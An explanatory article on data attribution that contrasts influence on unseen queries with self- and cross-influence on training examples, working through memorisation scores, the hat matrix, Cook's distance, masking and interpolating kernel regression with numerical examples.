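# Train-to-test and train-to-train data attribution: influence on unseen and on seen examples

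## Which example the influence is measured on

Data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to its training data. A model learns from a training set, such as a collection of labelled photographs, by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers fit the labels well. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as measuring the influence of each "training entity" on a "model behavior". The entity can be as small as a fragment of a word or as large as a whole dataset, but most researchers work with single examples. The behaviour is usually the model's prediction for a particular input, or the size of the error in that prediction. That input, together with its correct answer, is called the query.

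Much of the literature measures influence on queries the model never saw in training. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) set this pattern by applying an old tool from robust statistics to deep learning to find the training examples responsible for a given test prediction. This is out-of-sample, or train-to-test, influence. A second line of work, which goes back to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), takes its queries from the training set and often measures an example's influence on itself. This is in-sample, or train-to-train, influence. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the results can be very different and can mean different things.

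### One photograph and three queries

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) imagine a cat photograph labelled "chair". Suppose an engineer trains a model twice, once with this photograph among thousands of correctly labelled pictures and once without it. How much difference does the photograph make?

The query can be a picture of another cat that neither model was trained on. Both models will probably predict "cat", because one wrong label has little effect among thousands of correct ones. But if the unseen cat looks a lot like the mislabelled one, the model trained on the mistake may predict "chair".

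The query can also come from the training set, such as a second picture of the same cat with the right label. The mislabelled photograph still pushes the prediction towards "chair", but both models also trained on the second picture and its label, which counteracts this effect. Any change on this query depends partly on what the model learned from the mislabelled photograph and partly on how firmly it had already fitted the query's own label.

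Finally, the query can be the mislabelled photograph itself. A model trained on it can learn to answer "chair", while a model trained without it will answer "cat". The difference is about as large as it can be, and it counts as help because influence is measured against the label the photograph carries, whether or not that label is correct.

### Leave-one-out influence

Write $S$ for the training set, $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ for its $i$-th example (an input and its label), and $S^{\setminus i}$ for the training set with that example removed. The training algorithm $A$ turns a dataset into parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell(q;\theta)$ is a number for how badly the model with those parameters does on a query $q$, and lower is better. The leave-one-out influence of example $i$ on $q$ is then

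$$\mathrm{infl}(i,q) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[\ell(q;\theta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim A(S)}\big[\ell(q;\theta)\big],$$

that is, the expected loss without the example minus the expected loss with it. If the loss on the query is 0.9 without the example and 0.4 with it, the influence is 0.5. A positive value means that the example helps.

For models that choose a label, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, replace the loss with the probability of a correct answer. With $q=(x,y)$ and $h$ for the trained classifier, their formula is

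$$\mathrm{infl}(i,q) \;=\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x)=y]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x)=y].$$

The order of subtraction has switched because a high probability is good and a high loss is bad, so the sign means the same thing in both versions.

Both formulas average over training runs because the parameters start from random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and influence as a change in that distribution. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes every source of randomness, so that the same data always produce the same model. Averaging suits claims about an example, while fixing the randomness suits explaining one particular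 model.

Chen and colleagues also reweight training examples instead of deleting them. Each example has a weight of 1 in the training loss, where a weight of 0 would remove it, and they compute how fast the result on the query changes as the weight moves slightly away from 1. Koh and Liang had used the same method to avoid retraining. It approximates leave-one-out influence, but its accuracy depends heavily on the model.

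Sign conventions differ between papers. Koh and Liang's score is the rate at which the loss on the query rises as the training example gains weight, so a positive value means harm. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the loss with the example from the loss without it, so that a positive value means help. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) subtracts in the same order but uses the model's raw output instead of the loss. The sign then gives the direction in which the output moved, and whether that is help or harm depends on which direction is better.

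Correctly labelled training examples can also do harm. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found a correctly labelled 7 in the training set that made the model less confident in the right answer for a 7 in the test set. This happened because the two images were very different as inputs to the model.

### The influence matrix

Computing the influence of every training example on every query gives a table, the influence matrix, with one column per training example and one row per query. Chen and colleagues define theirs over test queries only. Meeus and colleagues built a square one for a small language model, with the same 1,500 training texts along both sides. Stacking the two layouts puts every kind of influence in one place:

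| Query | Effect of photograph 1 | Effect of photograph 2 | Effect of photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 (training) | self-influence | cross-influence | cross-influence |
| Photograph 2 (training) | cross-influence | self-influence | cross-influence |
| Photograph 3 (training) | cross-influence | cross-influence | self-influence |
| Unseen photograph | out-of-sample | out-of-sample | out-of-sample |

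Self-influence, on the diagonal, is the effect of a training example on the model's prediction for that same example. Cross-influence is its effect on the prediction for a different training example. Together they make up in-sample influence. (The hat matrix in linear regression, which records how much each training label affects each fitted value, is closely related to the upper block.) The table need not be symmetric. For example, photograph 1 may affect the prediction for photograph 2 much more than the reverse.

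A row shows which training examples influenced a given prediction, which is the usual attribution question. A column shows the effect of deleting one example. Triantafillou and colleagues use this to work out what removing data from a trained model means. If the data have low self-influence and low cross-influence, removal changes nothing. If only self-influence is high, the model can no longer predict those examples but keeps everything else. If both are high, its predictions for other examples get worse too. Deleting someone's holiday pictures could have any of these effects, and the diagonal entries aren't enough to determine which, because they measure only self-influence.

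The largest values tend to be on the diagonal, which Meeus and colleagues saw as a clear line across their matrix. Tong and colleagues prove a version of this for models with fewer parameters than training examples. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $\|\beta^*\|$ the length of the vector of true parameters. Under their assumptions, the size of an example's influence on the output for itself is at least of order $\|\beta^*\|^2/n$, while its influence on the output for an independent new example is at most of order $\|\beta^*\|/n$, ignoring small factors. The ratio is roughly $\|\beta^*\|$, which they expect to be much larger than 1 in large models. The theorem doesn't cover the many neural networks that have more parameters than training examples, but it gives a reason to expect that a method which ranks examples well on the diagonal may be picking up a much stronger signal than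 exists anywhere in the bottom row.

The rule about the diagonal has exceptions. Meeus and colleagues also trained 1,000 models to estimate a full matrix for 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. They then searched for photographs on which no single training example dominated. The most extreme case had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate photograph had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

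### Memorised and generalised

Feldman arrived at self-influence from another direction, while asking why neural networks fit even the odd and mislabelled examples in their training data. To make the question precise Feldman needed a definition of memorising a label, and gave this one:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) \;=\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

A training example's influence on itself is its memorisation score. Feldman and Zhang point out that their formulas for the two are identical when the query is $q=(x_i,y_i)$. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) makes the same connection for Koh and Liang's influence functions, which researchers generally apply to test examples but which measure memorisation when applied to the training example itself.

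Feldman regards a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed constant, meaning that the model fits the label well but would not have predicted it from the rest of the data. The cutoff is a convention, and Feldman suggests 0.5 as an example.

The score is a difference between two probabilities, so different pairs can give the same score. For the cat labelled "chair", the probabilities might be 1 with the photograph and 0 without it, which gives a score of 1. For an ordinary tabby with the right label, they might both be 1, which gives a score of 0. The model has then generalised to the photograph, in the sense that it could have worked out the label from other pictures. But the score is also 0 when both probabilities are 0, and in that case the model has learned nothing about the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*,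 found such cases among the hardest documents in their data, which scored low because even the models trained on them could not predict them. So a low score is evidence of generalisation only if the model gets the example right. Image classifiers usually get their training examples right, and for them, as Feldman and Zhang note, the score is typically one minus the chance of a correct answer without the example.

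"Generalise" also has a wider meaning. Triantafillou and colleagues describe training as reducing the error on a finite dataset, and learning, which they equate with generalising, as reducing the expected error on the whole distribution the dataset came from. In this wider sense, a model can both memorise an example and generalise from it. A photograph of a rare breed of dog can have a high score on the diagonal, because nothing else in the training set resembles it, and also a high value further down its column, because it helps the model recognise that breed in unseen pictures. Overfitting is different from both. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, object to the habit of equating it with memorisation, partly because the usual measure of overfitting, the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data, is an average and cannot single out any example.

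### Memorising without reciting

People usually say a language model has memorised a passage if it can recite it. Researchers test this by giving the model the opening words and checking whether it produces the rest. The memorisation score measures something else, and its results can differ greatly from those of this test.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the score to text by using the share of next tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly. In news data, an item in capital letters about employment discrimination scored 0.65, while two stock-market reports written from one template with different company names scored about 0.036 each. The template was easy to learn, but removing any single report made almost no difference because the training data held many near-copies. The researchers wanted the score to work this way because they were looking for rare details that a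 model could have learned from only one document. Tests based on recitation mostly find boilerplate and famous phrases instead.

The same property can mislead someone checking whether a model will recite private or copyrighted text. Meeus and colleagues compared unique question-and-answer records with records for which they had planted near-duplicates in the training data. Average self-influence, measured as a reduction in loss, was 1.41 for the unique records and 0.495 for the others, so an auditor relying on it alone would have worried more about the unique records. But when the researchers prompted the model with the questions, its output matched the true answers far better for the records with near-duplicates. Their average BLEU score, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.363, compared with 0.070 for the unique records.

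### Terms that change meaning

"Cross-influence" has no settled meaning. Usynin and colleagues use it for the effect of a training example on a test example, which is out-of-sample influence. Triantafillou and colleagues use it for the effect of one training example on another, and credit the term to *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025). But that paper defines it for any two records, whether or not the query was in the training set, with memorisation as the special case where the two records are the same. Its baseline also replaces the record with a random one, whereas leave-one-out deletes it. The dataset therefore keeps its size, and the record's effect is compared with that of an average record in its place. Kulynych and colleagues subtract the baseline from the value with the record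 present, so with an ordinary loss, a helpful record has negative cross-influence.

The term "in-sample" can also be confusing. In statistics textbooks, "in-sample error" means the error a model would make on the training inputs if each were given a freshly drawn label, which differs from the error on the training data itself. For the photographs, this would mean asking new people to label the same pictures. They would label the cat "cat", so a model that had memorised "chair" would be wrong. In-sample influence keeps the original label, so "chair" counts as correct on that query.

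## Linear regression, where both influences can be computed exactly

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input measurement by a coefficient and adding up the results. Least squares, the standard way to train it, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training examples. Statisticians studied which training examples such a model depends on decades before deep learning, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces data attribution back to that work. For most models, finding an example's exact leave-one-out influence requires retraining without that example, but for least squares a short formula gives it for both seen and unseen queries.

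### One formula for every query

Let $x_i$ be the input of training example $i$, written as a list of $p$ numbers, and let $X$ be the table with one such list per row. For a straight line, the list holds a constant 1 and the horizontal position, so $p=2$. If $y$ is the list of labels, the least-squares coefficients are

$$b=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

provided the inverse exists. Now train without example $i$ and call the resulting coefficients $b_{-i}$. This model predicts $x_i^\top b_{-i}$ for the missing example. The label minus that prediction is the leave-one-out residual, $e_{-i}=y_i-x_i^\top b_{-i}$.

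Suppose someone puts example $i$ back, but with its label changed to $x_i^\top b_{-i}$. Training on all the examples then gives $b_{-i}$ again, because those coefficients already minimise the error on the other examples and make no error at all on the altered one. So $b$ and $b_{-i}$ both come from the formula above, applied to two lists of labels that differ only in entry $i$, by the amount $e_{-i}$. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by the input $x$ of any query gives

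$$x^\top b-x^\top b_{-i}\;=\;\underbrace{x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i}_{\text{transfer weight}}\;\times\;\underbrace{e_{-i}}_{\text{leave-one-out residual}}.$$

The left-hand side is the change in the prediction when we add example $i$ to the training set. The leave-one-out residual measures the error on example $i$ of a model trained on the other examples, and it is the same for every query. The transfer weight measures how much that error changes the prediction for this particular query, and it depends only on the inputs, not on the labels. The formula is the same whether or not the query was in the training set.

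When the query is the training example itself, the transfer weight is the example's leverage, $h_{ii}=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$. The fitted value has then moved a fraction $h_{ii}$ of the way from the leave-one-out prediction to the label, which leaves an ordinary residual of

$$e_i=(1-h_{ii})\,e_{-i}.$$

Dividing the ordinary residual by $1-h_{ii}$ therefore recovers the leave-one-out residual without retraining. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) and *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978) used this shortcut when fitting one extra regression per data point was a real computational burden. More recently, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) applies it to the last layer of neural networks to estimate how easily an outsider could tell that a given example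 was in the training data.

The division matters most for examples with high leverage, whose ordinary residuals can be misleadingly small. Hoaglin and Welsch used data on ten wooden beams to predict strength from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 6 had a residual of 0.450, and beam 4 had a residual of −0.167. But beam 4 had a leverage of 0.604, against 0.148 for beam 6, and including it moved its own fitted value by −0.256, more than three times as far as beam 6 moved its own. Neither of beam 4's measurements was extreme, but their combination was unusual, which is hard to spot on a plot with more than two input variables.

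### Five points on a line

A smaller dataset shows all the parts at once. Take five training examples at $x=0,1,2,3,9$ with labels $0,1,2,3,0$. The first four lie exactly on the line $y=x$, and the last is a long way below it. Hoaglin and Welsch give the transfer weights for a straight line as

$$\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean training position. Here the mean is 3 and the sum in the denominator is 50, so the weight is $0.2+(x-3)(x_i-3)/50$. The table gives every weight, along with the predictions from a model trained without the last example and from one trained with it.

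| Query | Weight of $x=0$ | Weight of $x=1$ | Weight of $x=2$ | Weight of $x=3$ | Weight of $x=9$ | Prediction without last example | Prediction with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ (seen) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0 | 1.44 |
| $x=1$ (seen) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 1 | 1.36 |
| $x=2$ (seen) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2 | 1.28 |
| $x=3$ (seen) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 | 1.20 |
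| $x=9$ (seen) | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 9 | 0.72 |
| $x=15$ (unseen) | −0.52 | −0.28 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 15 | 0.24 |

Without the last example, the model predicts 9 at $x=9$. The label there is 0, so the leave-one-out residual is −9. Multiplying this residual by the weights in the column for $x=9$ gives every change in the last two columns. The example's own fitted value changes by $0.92\times(-9)=-8.28$, from 9 to 0.72. At $x=0$ the weight is negative, so the prediction rises by $-0.16\times(-9)=1.44$. At the unseen $x=15$, the prediction falls by 14.76, from 15 to 0.24, which is more than it falls at $x=9$.

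The ordinary residual of the last example is only −0.72, smaller in magnitude than the 1.80 at $x=3$, even though the example at $x=3$ is perfectly consistent with its three neighbours. Someone who searched for bad data by looking for large residuals would pick the wrong example. First-order estimates of influence are also misleading here, because they use −0.72 in place of −9.

These are changes in predictions. To turn them into help or harm, a query needs a label. Suppose the loss is the squared error, the query's label differs from the leave-one-out prediction by $u$, and including the example moves the prediction by $\Delta$. The influence is then

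$$u^2-(u-\Delta)^2=\Delta(2u-\Delta).$$

The influence is positive when the prediction moves towards the label and doesn't overshoot by too much. For the example itself, $u=e_{-i}$ and $\Delta=h_{ii}e_{-i}$, so self-influence equals $h_{ii}(2-h_{ii})e_{-i}^2$, which is never negative. Training on the last example cuts its own loss from 81 to 0.52, but raises the losses on all four of the others from 0 to between 0.13 and 3.24.

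An unseen query at $x=9$ with the label 9, which lies on the line $y=x$, has the same change in prediction, from 9 to 0.72, because its input is the same. But its loss rises from 0 to 68.6. In this model, a seen and an unseen query with identical inputs always have identical changes in prediction, so only the label determines whether the change greatly reduces the loss or greatly increases it.

### What training on a query does to its weights

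The first five rows of the table form the hat matrix,

$$H=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top,$$

which turns the list of labels into the list of fitted values. Statisticians write a fitted value as $\hat y$, "y-hat", and the statistician John Tukey named the matrix after that. Its entry $h_{ij}$ is the transfer weight between training examples $i$ and $j$. It also answers a simpler question, how far the fitted value for $i$ moves when label $j$ changes by one unit and everything else stays put. Plummer (2026), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, uses this as the definition of leverage: the rate at which a fitted value responds to its own label.

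The hat matrix is symmetric, so $h_{ij}=h_{ji}$, but two examples affect each other's fitted values by different amounts because each weight multiplies a different leave-one-out residual. The examples at $x=0$ and $x=9$ share a weight of −0.16, yet the example at $x=9$ moves the fitted value at $x=0$ by 1.44, while the example at $x=0$ moves the fitted value at $x=9$ by only 0.37.

The matrix has a second property, $H^2=H$. If someone replaced the labels with the fitted values and trained again, the fit would stay the same, since those values already lie on the line. Working out a diagonal entry of $H^2$ and using the symmetry gives

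$$h_{ii}=\sum_j h_{ij}^2=h_{ii}^2+\sum_{j\ne i}h_{ij}^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{j\neq i}h_{ij}^2=h_{ii}(1-h_{ii}).$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so leverage lies between 0 and 1. The equation also limits the size of an example's weights on the other training examples. For the last example, with leverage 0.92, the squares of these weights add up to $0.0256+0.0016+0.0064+0.04=0.0736$, which equals $0.92\times0.08$ as the equation requires, so none of these weights could have been larger than 0.27 in size. Beam 4 shows a milder version of this pattern, with a leverage of 0.604 and no weight on another beam above 0.275. In ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, the squares can add up to less than $h_{ii}(1-h_{ii})$ but never to more.

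High leverage therefore forces small weights on other training examples, but the effects can still be large because the leave-one-out residual has no upper limit. If the last label were −1,000 instead of 0, the weights would be the same and the fitted value at $x=3$ would fall by about 202. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe this weakness of least squares when they say that a single outlier can shift the model arbitrarily far.

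The constraint does determine how an example's effect is divided between itself and the other training examples. Whatever the labels are, the squared changes in the other examples' fitted values add up to $(1-h_{ii})/h_{ii}$ times the squared change in the example's own fitted value. This ratio is 0.09 for a leverage of 0.92, and 4 at $x=3$, where the leverage is 0.2. The leverages add up to $p$, so with 1,000 examples and 10 coefficients the average leverage is 0.01, which gives a ratio of 99. An example with that leverage has most of its effect on other training examples, but the effect is spread over so many of them that none of their fitted values changes much.

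Influence on an unseen query has no such limit. The last example's weight on a query at position $x$ is $0.12x-0.16$, which is 1.64 at $x=15$ and 11.84 at $x=100$. The training set has no label at $x=15$ to constrain the fitted line there, so the line can move freely.

Influence on unseen queries does have a limit when it is measured in standard errors. Cook divided the change in a prediction by that prediction's standard error, which is roughly how far the prediction would typically vary if the label noise were different. On this scale, an example never moves any prediction, seen or unseen, by more than it moves its own. In the five-point data, the last example moves its own fitted value by 5.87 standard errors and the prediction at $x=15$ by 5.72. The raw change at $x=15$, 14.76, is much larger than the raw change in the example's own fitted value, but the standard error is also larger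 that far from the data. Cook concluded that if an example has a negligible effect on its own fitted value, there is no need to check its effect on other predictions. That is sound advice for judging statistical significance, but less so for someone who has to act on the prediction at $x=15$ and cares about the raw change.

The most extreme case is a leverage of exactly 1. The model then fits that example perfectly whatever its label, and all its weights on other training examples are zero. Hoaglin and Welsch describe this as the model dedicating a parameter to one observation. It happens if four of the training examples sit at $x=0$ and the fifth at $x=9$, because only the fifth carries any information about the slope. Changing its label by one unit moves its own fitted value by one unit and moves none of the other fitted values. But it moves the prediction at $x=15$ by 1.67 units. Anyone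 who looked only at the training set would conclude that the model had memorised this example in isolation, when in fact it controls every prediction away from $x=0$. (Leave-one-out has no answer here, since infinitely many lines fit the other four examples equally well.)

### Four ways of summarising the effects

The changes in prediction can be arranged in a table with the same layout as the influence matrix. Peña and Yohai (1991), in *The Detection of Influential Subsets in Linear Regression Using an Influence Matrix*, build this table for the training examples. The classical regression diagnostics mostly differ in which entries of the table they use, though their formulas look unrelated.

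DFFITS uses the diagonal. It divides the change in an example's own fitted value, $h_{ii}e_{-i}$, by an estimate of that value's standard error. *Influence Measures for Multiple Regression* describes it as the number of standard deviations by which the fitted value changes when the observation is removed. The noise estimate in the standard error comes from a model trained without the example, so a bad example can't inflate it. For the last of the five points, DFFITS is infinite, because the other four lie exactly on a line and their estimated noise is zero. The undivided change, −8.28, is still usable.

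Cook's distance uses a whole column of training examples. Cook defined it as the distance between the coefficients with and without example $i$, which works out as the sum of squared changes in all the fitted values, divided by $p$ times the estimated noise variance $s^2$:

$$D_i=\frac{1}{p\,s^2}\sum_{j}\big(h_{ij}\,e_{-i}\big)^2=\frac{h_{ii}\,e_{-i}^2}{p\,s^2}.$$

The second step follows from $H^2=H$, so although the definition involves every training example, computing the answer requires only the example's own leverage and leave-one-out residual. The share of Cook's distance that comes from the example's effect on itself is exactly $h_{ii}$, which is 92% for the last example and 20% for the one at $x=3$. This simplification also explains why DFFITS and Cook's distance are described as very similar in the manual for the statistics package SAS. The square of DFFITS, divided by $p$, differs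 from Cook's distance only in the estimate of the noise. In this model, the diagonal entry and the leverage together determine the total size of the other entries in the column.

Cook tried the measure on a well-known dataset of US employment from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest standardised residual and 1962 had the highest leverage, but removing 1951 changed the coefficients most. Its Cook's distance was 0.61, against 0.23 for 1956 and 0.47 for 1962. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

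PRESS, a criterion that the statistician David Allen proposed in 1974 for choosing input variables, adds up the squared leave-one-out residuals and doesn't use the table of effects. Each of these residuals is an error on an example the model wasn't fitted to, so PRESS estimates how well the model would do on new data. Golub, Heath and Wahba equate it with ordinary cross-validation. For the five points it comes to 92.6, of which the last example contributes 81. The ordinary squared residuals add up to 6.48. Golub and colleagues proposed a variant, generalised cross-validation, that in effect gives every example the average leverage. On the same scale it comes to 18, because it scales up the last example's small residual by the same factor as the others.

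Peña's statistic uses a row. Peña (2005), in *A New Statistic for Influence in Linear Regression*, turned Cook's question around and asked how much one fitted value changes as each training example in turn leaves the data. The formula, with a misprint corrected from the version in Türkan and Toktamis (2013), in *Detection of Influential Observations in Semiparametric Regression Model*, is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{p\,s^2\,h_{ii}}\sum_j\big(h_{ij}\,e_{-j}\big)^2.$$

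| Training example | Leave-one-out residual | Change in own fitted value | Cook's distance | Peña's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | −2.32 | −0.88 | 0.47 | 1.91 |
| $x=1$ | −0.50 | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| $x=2$ | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| $x=3$ | 2.25 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 4.29 |
| $x=9$ | −9.00 | −8.28 | 17.25 | 17.34 |

The example at $x=3$ shows the difference between a column and a row. It has little effect on the fit, so its Cook's distance is low. But the last example moves the fitted value at $x=3$ by 1.8, so Peña's statistic there is the second highest. The sum in the formula includes the case $j=i$, so the statistic also counts each example's influence on itself. This self-influence makes up more than 99% of the statistic for the last example.

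In *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, Chatterjee and Hadi (1986) called the number of such measures "bewilderingly large" and concluded that three of them, together with some plots, were enough. All the measures above describe only training examples, so none has a row for $x=15$. Cook's bound does cover unseen queries, but only in units of standard error.

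### Two bad examples can hide each other

Suppose the dataset contains the bad example twice, so two of the six training examples have $x=9$ and label 0. Removing one copy now changes the fitted line very little, because the other copy still pulls it down. The leave-one-out residual shrinks from −9 to −0.72, and the leverage falls from 0.92 to 0.48. The leverage of a duplicated example can't exceed 0.5, because its weight on the exact copy equals its leverage $h_{ii}$ and the squares of its weights on all the other examples sum to $h_{ii}(1-h_{ii})$, so $h_{ii}^2 \le h_{ii}(1-h_{ii})$.

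Cook's distance for each copy is 0.07, down from 17.25 and lower than the 0.61 and 0.28 for the correct examples at $x=0$ and $x=3$. Yet removing both copies would restore the line $y=x$ and move the fitted value at $x=9$ from 0.375 back to 9. Cook's distance for the pair is 46. Statisticians call this masking, and it affects every method that removes one example at a time.

Peña and Yohai found masking in real data on international phone calls from Belgium, where the figures for six consecutive years were badly wrong. The largest Cook's distance for a single year was 0.27, and the next largest, 0.22, was for a year with correct data. For the six bad years together, it was 6.74. To find masked examples, they compared the columns of the table of effects. Two examples that mask each other push the fitted values in the same direction, so their columns are nearly proportional even when the entries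 in both are small. Peña and Yohai identified the six years by looking for groups of such columns.

Peña's later statistic is computed from the rows. In the six-point data, it is between 0.81 and 0.91 for each correct example and 0.21 for each copy of the bad one, so it separates the two groups cleanly, which Cook's distance doesn't. But the rule that Türkan and Toktamis report flags only unusually high values, so it would miss the bad examples, whose values are low.

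In larger datasets the rule can work very well. Türkan and Toktamis adapted the statistic to a model that is part straight line and part smooth curve, and tested it on simulated datasets of 250 examples in which a fifth were outliers with high leverage. The adapted statistic found 98% of these outliers on average, compared with 62% for the best of three versions of Cook's distance, but it failed on outliers with low leverage.

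## What happens when a model fits its training data exactly

In linear regression, a leverage of exactly 1 is rare. But a model with more parameters than training examples can often fit every training label exactly, which is called interpolation, and then every example has a leverage of 1. If we delete example $i$ and retrain, any other example $j$ is still in the training set, so the new model also predicts $y_j$ exactly. Cross-influence is therefore zero for every pair of training examples. This argument doesn't apply to self-influence or out-of-sample influence, because in those cases at least one of the two models was not trained on the query.

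### Kernel regression with a vanishing penalty

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of a query's similarities to the training inputs. Training chooses the weights to make the squared errors small, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that favours smoother functions. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between training inputs and $k_x$ the list of similarities between a query $x$ and each of them. The prediction is then

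$$f(x)=k_x^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

and the predictions on the training set are $Ay$, where

$$A=K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}=I-\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

This matrix does the job of the hat matrix. If $K$ has an inverse, the last term disappears as $\lambda$ goes to zero, and $A$ becomes the identity. Each training prediction then depends on its own label and on no other. (An exact duplicate in the training set leaves $K$ without an inverse, and if the two copies have different labels, no function can fit both.)

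As in linear regression, adding example $i$ changes a prediction by a transfer weight times the leave-one-out residual. The weights are now the entries of $k_x^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) shows that the residual also keeps its old form, $(y_i-f(x_i))/(1-A_{ii})$. Without a penalty this is zero divided by zero, but Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, found the limit. The top and the bottom both contain a factor of $\lambda$, and cancelling it leaves

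$$e_{-i}=\frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

*Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) derives a similar shortcut for least squares with more coefficients than examples. When the model fits its training data exactly, including an example in training moves the prediction for that example all the way to its label. Self-influence, measured as this change in prediction, therefore equals the leave-one-out residual. Gradient-based estimates miss this influence because they use the ordinary residual, which is zero. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) calls this failure "interpolation collapse".

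### Two training points and one unseen query

Take two training points, both with the label 1, and a kernel value of 0.5 between them. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself. An unseen query has kernel values of 0.8 with the first point and 0.6 with the second. With no penalty,

$$K^{-1}y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.667\\0.667\end{pmatrix},$$

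so the model predicts $0.667\times(0.8+0.6)=0.933$ for the query and 1 for both training points.

Without the first point, the model's prediction at any input is the kernel value between that input and the second point. The prediction falls from 0.933 to 0.6 at the query and from 1 to 0.5 at the first point, and it stays at 1 at the second point. The change of 0.333 at the query is the leave-one-out residual, 0.5, times the first point's transfer weight on the query, 0.667.

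The next table shows how the model gets there as the penalty shrinks.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | First point's weight on itself | Its weight on the second point | Change in its own prediction | Change at the second point | Change at the unseen query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.333 |
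| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 |

In squared error, the first point's self-influence is 0.25 and its cross-influence is 0. Its influence on the unseen query is 0.156 if the query's label is 1 and −0.511 if the label is 0.

Two points can have zero cross-influence even when each carries information about the other. If we keep the first point out of the training set and treat it as an unseen query, adding the second point raises the prediction there from 0 to 0.5. When the first point is in the training set, its own label makes that information redundant. Meeus and colleagues could find a large cross-influence between near-duplicate photographs only because some of the models they compared did not fit the query photograph's label. Either training stopped short of a perfect fit, or the photograph was missing from those models' training sets.

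Removing a training point can also change the prediction on an unseen query much more than any training prediction. Suppose the two training points are nearly identical, with a kernel value of 0.99, but have the labels 1 and 0. For a query with kernel values of 0.8 and 0.72, the model predicts 4.38, although no label is above 1. Without the first point, it would predict 0. The function has to be very steep to fit two conflicting labels at almost the same place, and it overshoots nearby. This isn't visible in the training predictions, which match the labels exactly.

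When many functions fit the training data exactly, they give the same outputs on the training inputs and can differ elsewhere. Cross-influence is zero whichever function the training algorithm picks, but out-of-sample influence depends on the choice. Kernel regression with a vanishing penalty picks the function with the smallest norm, which is roughly the smoothest. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability* (2020) argues that this choice minimises a bound on how sensitive the model is to leaving out one example.

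### Neural networks and the tangent kernel

A neural network also has a kernel, called the tangent kernel. For any input, the gradient of the network's output shows how sensitive that output is to each parameter. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients, and it measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, use two such tables. The train-train kernel $K_{SS}$ compares training examples with one another, and the test-train kernel $K_{QS}$ compares unseen queries with training examples. Write $U_S$ and $U_Q$ for the network's outputs on the $n$ training examples and on the queries. If training minimises squared error in very small steps, the outputs move according to

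$$\frac{dU_S}{dt}=-\frac1n K_{SS}\,(U_S-y),\qquad \frac{dU_Q}{dt}=-\frac1n K_{QS}\,(U_S-y).$$

The same list of training errors drives both equations, and only the kernel differs.

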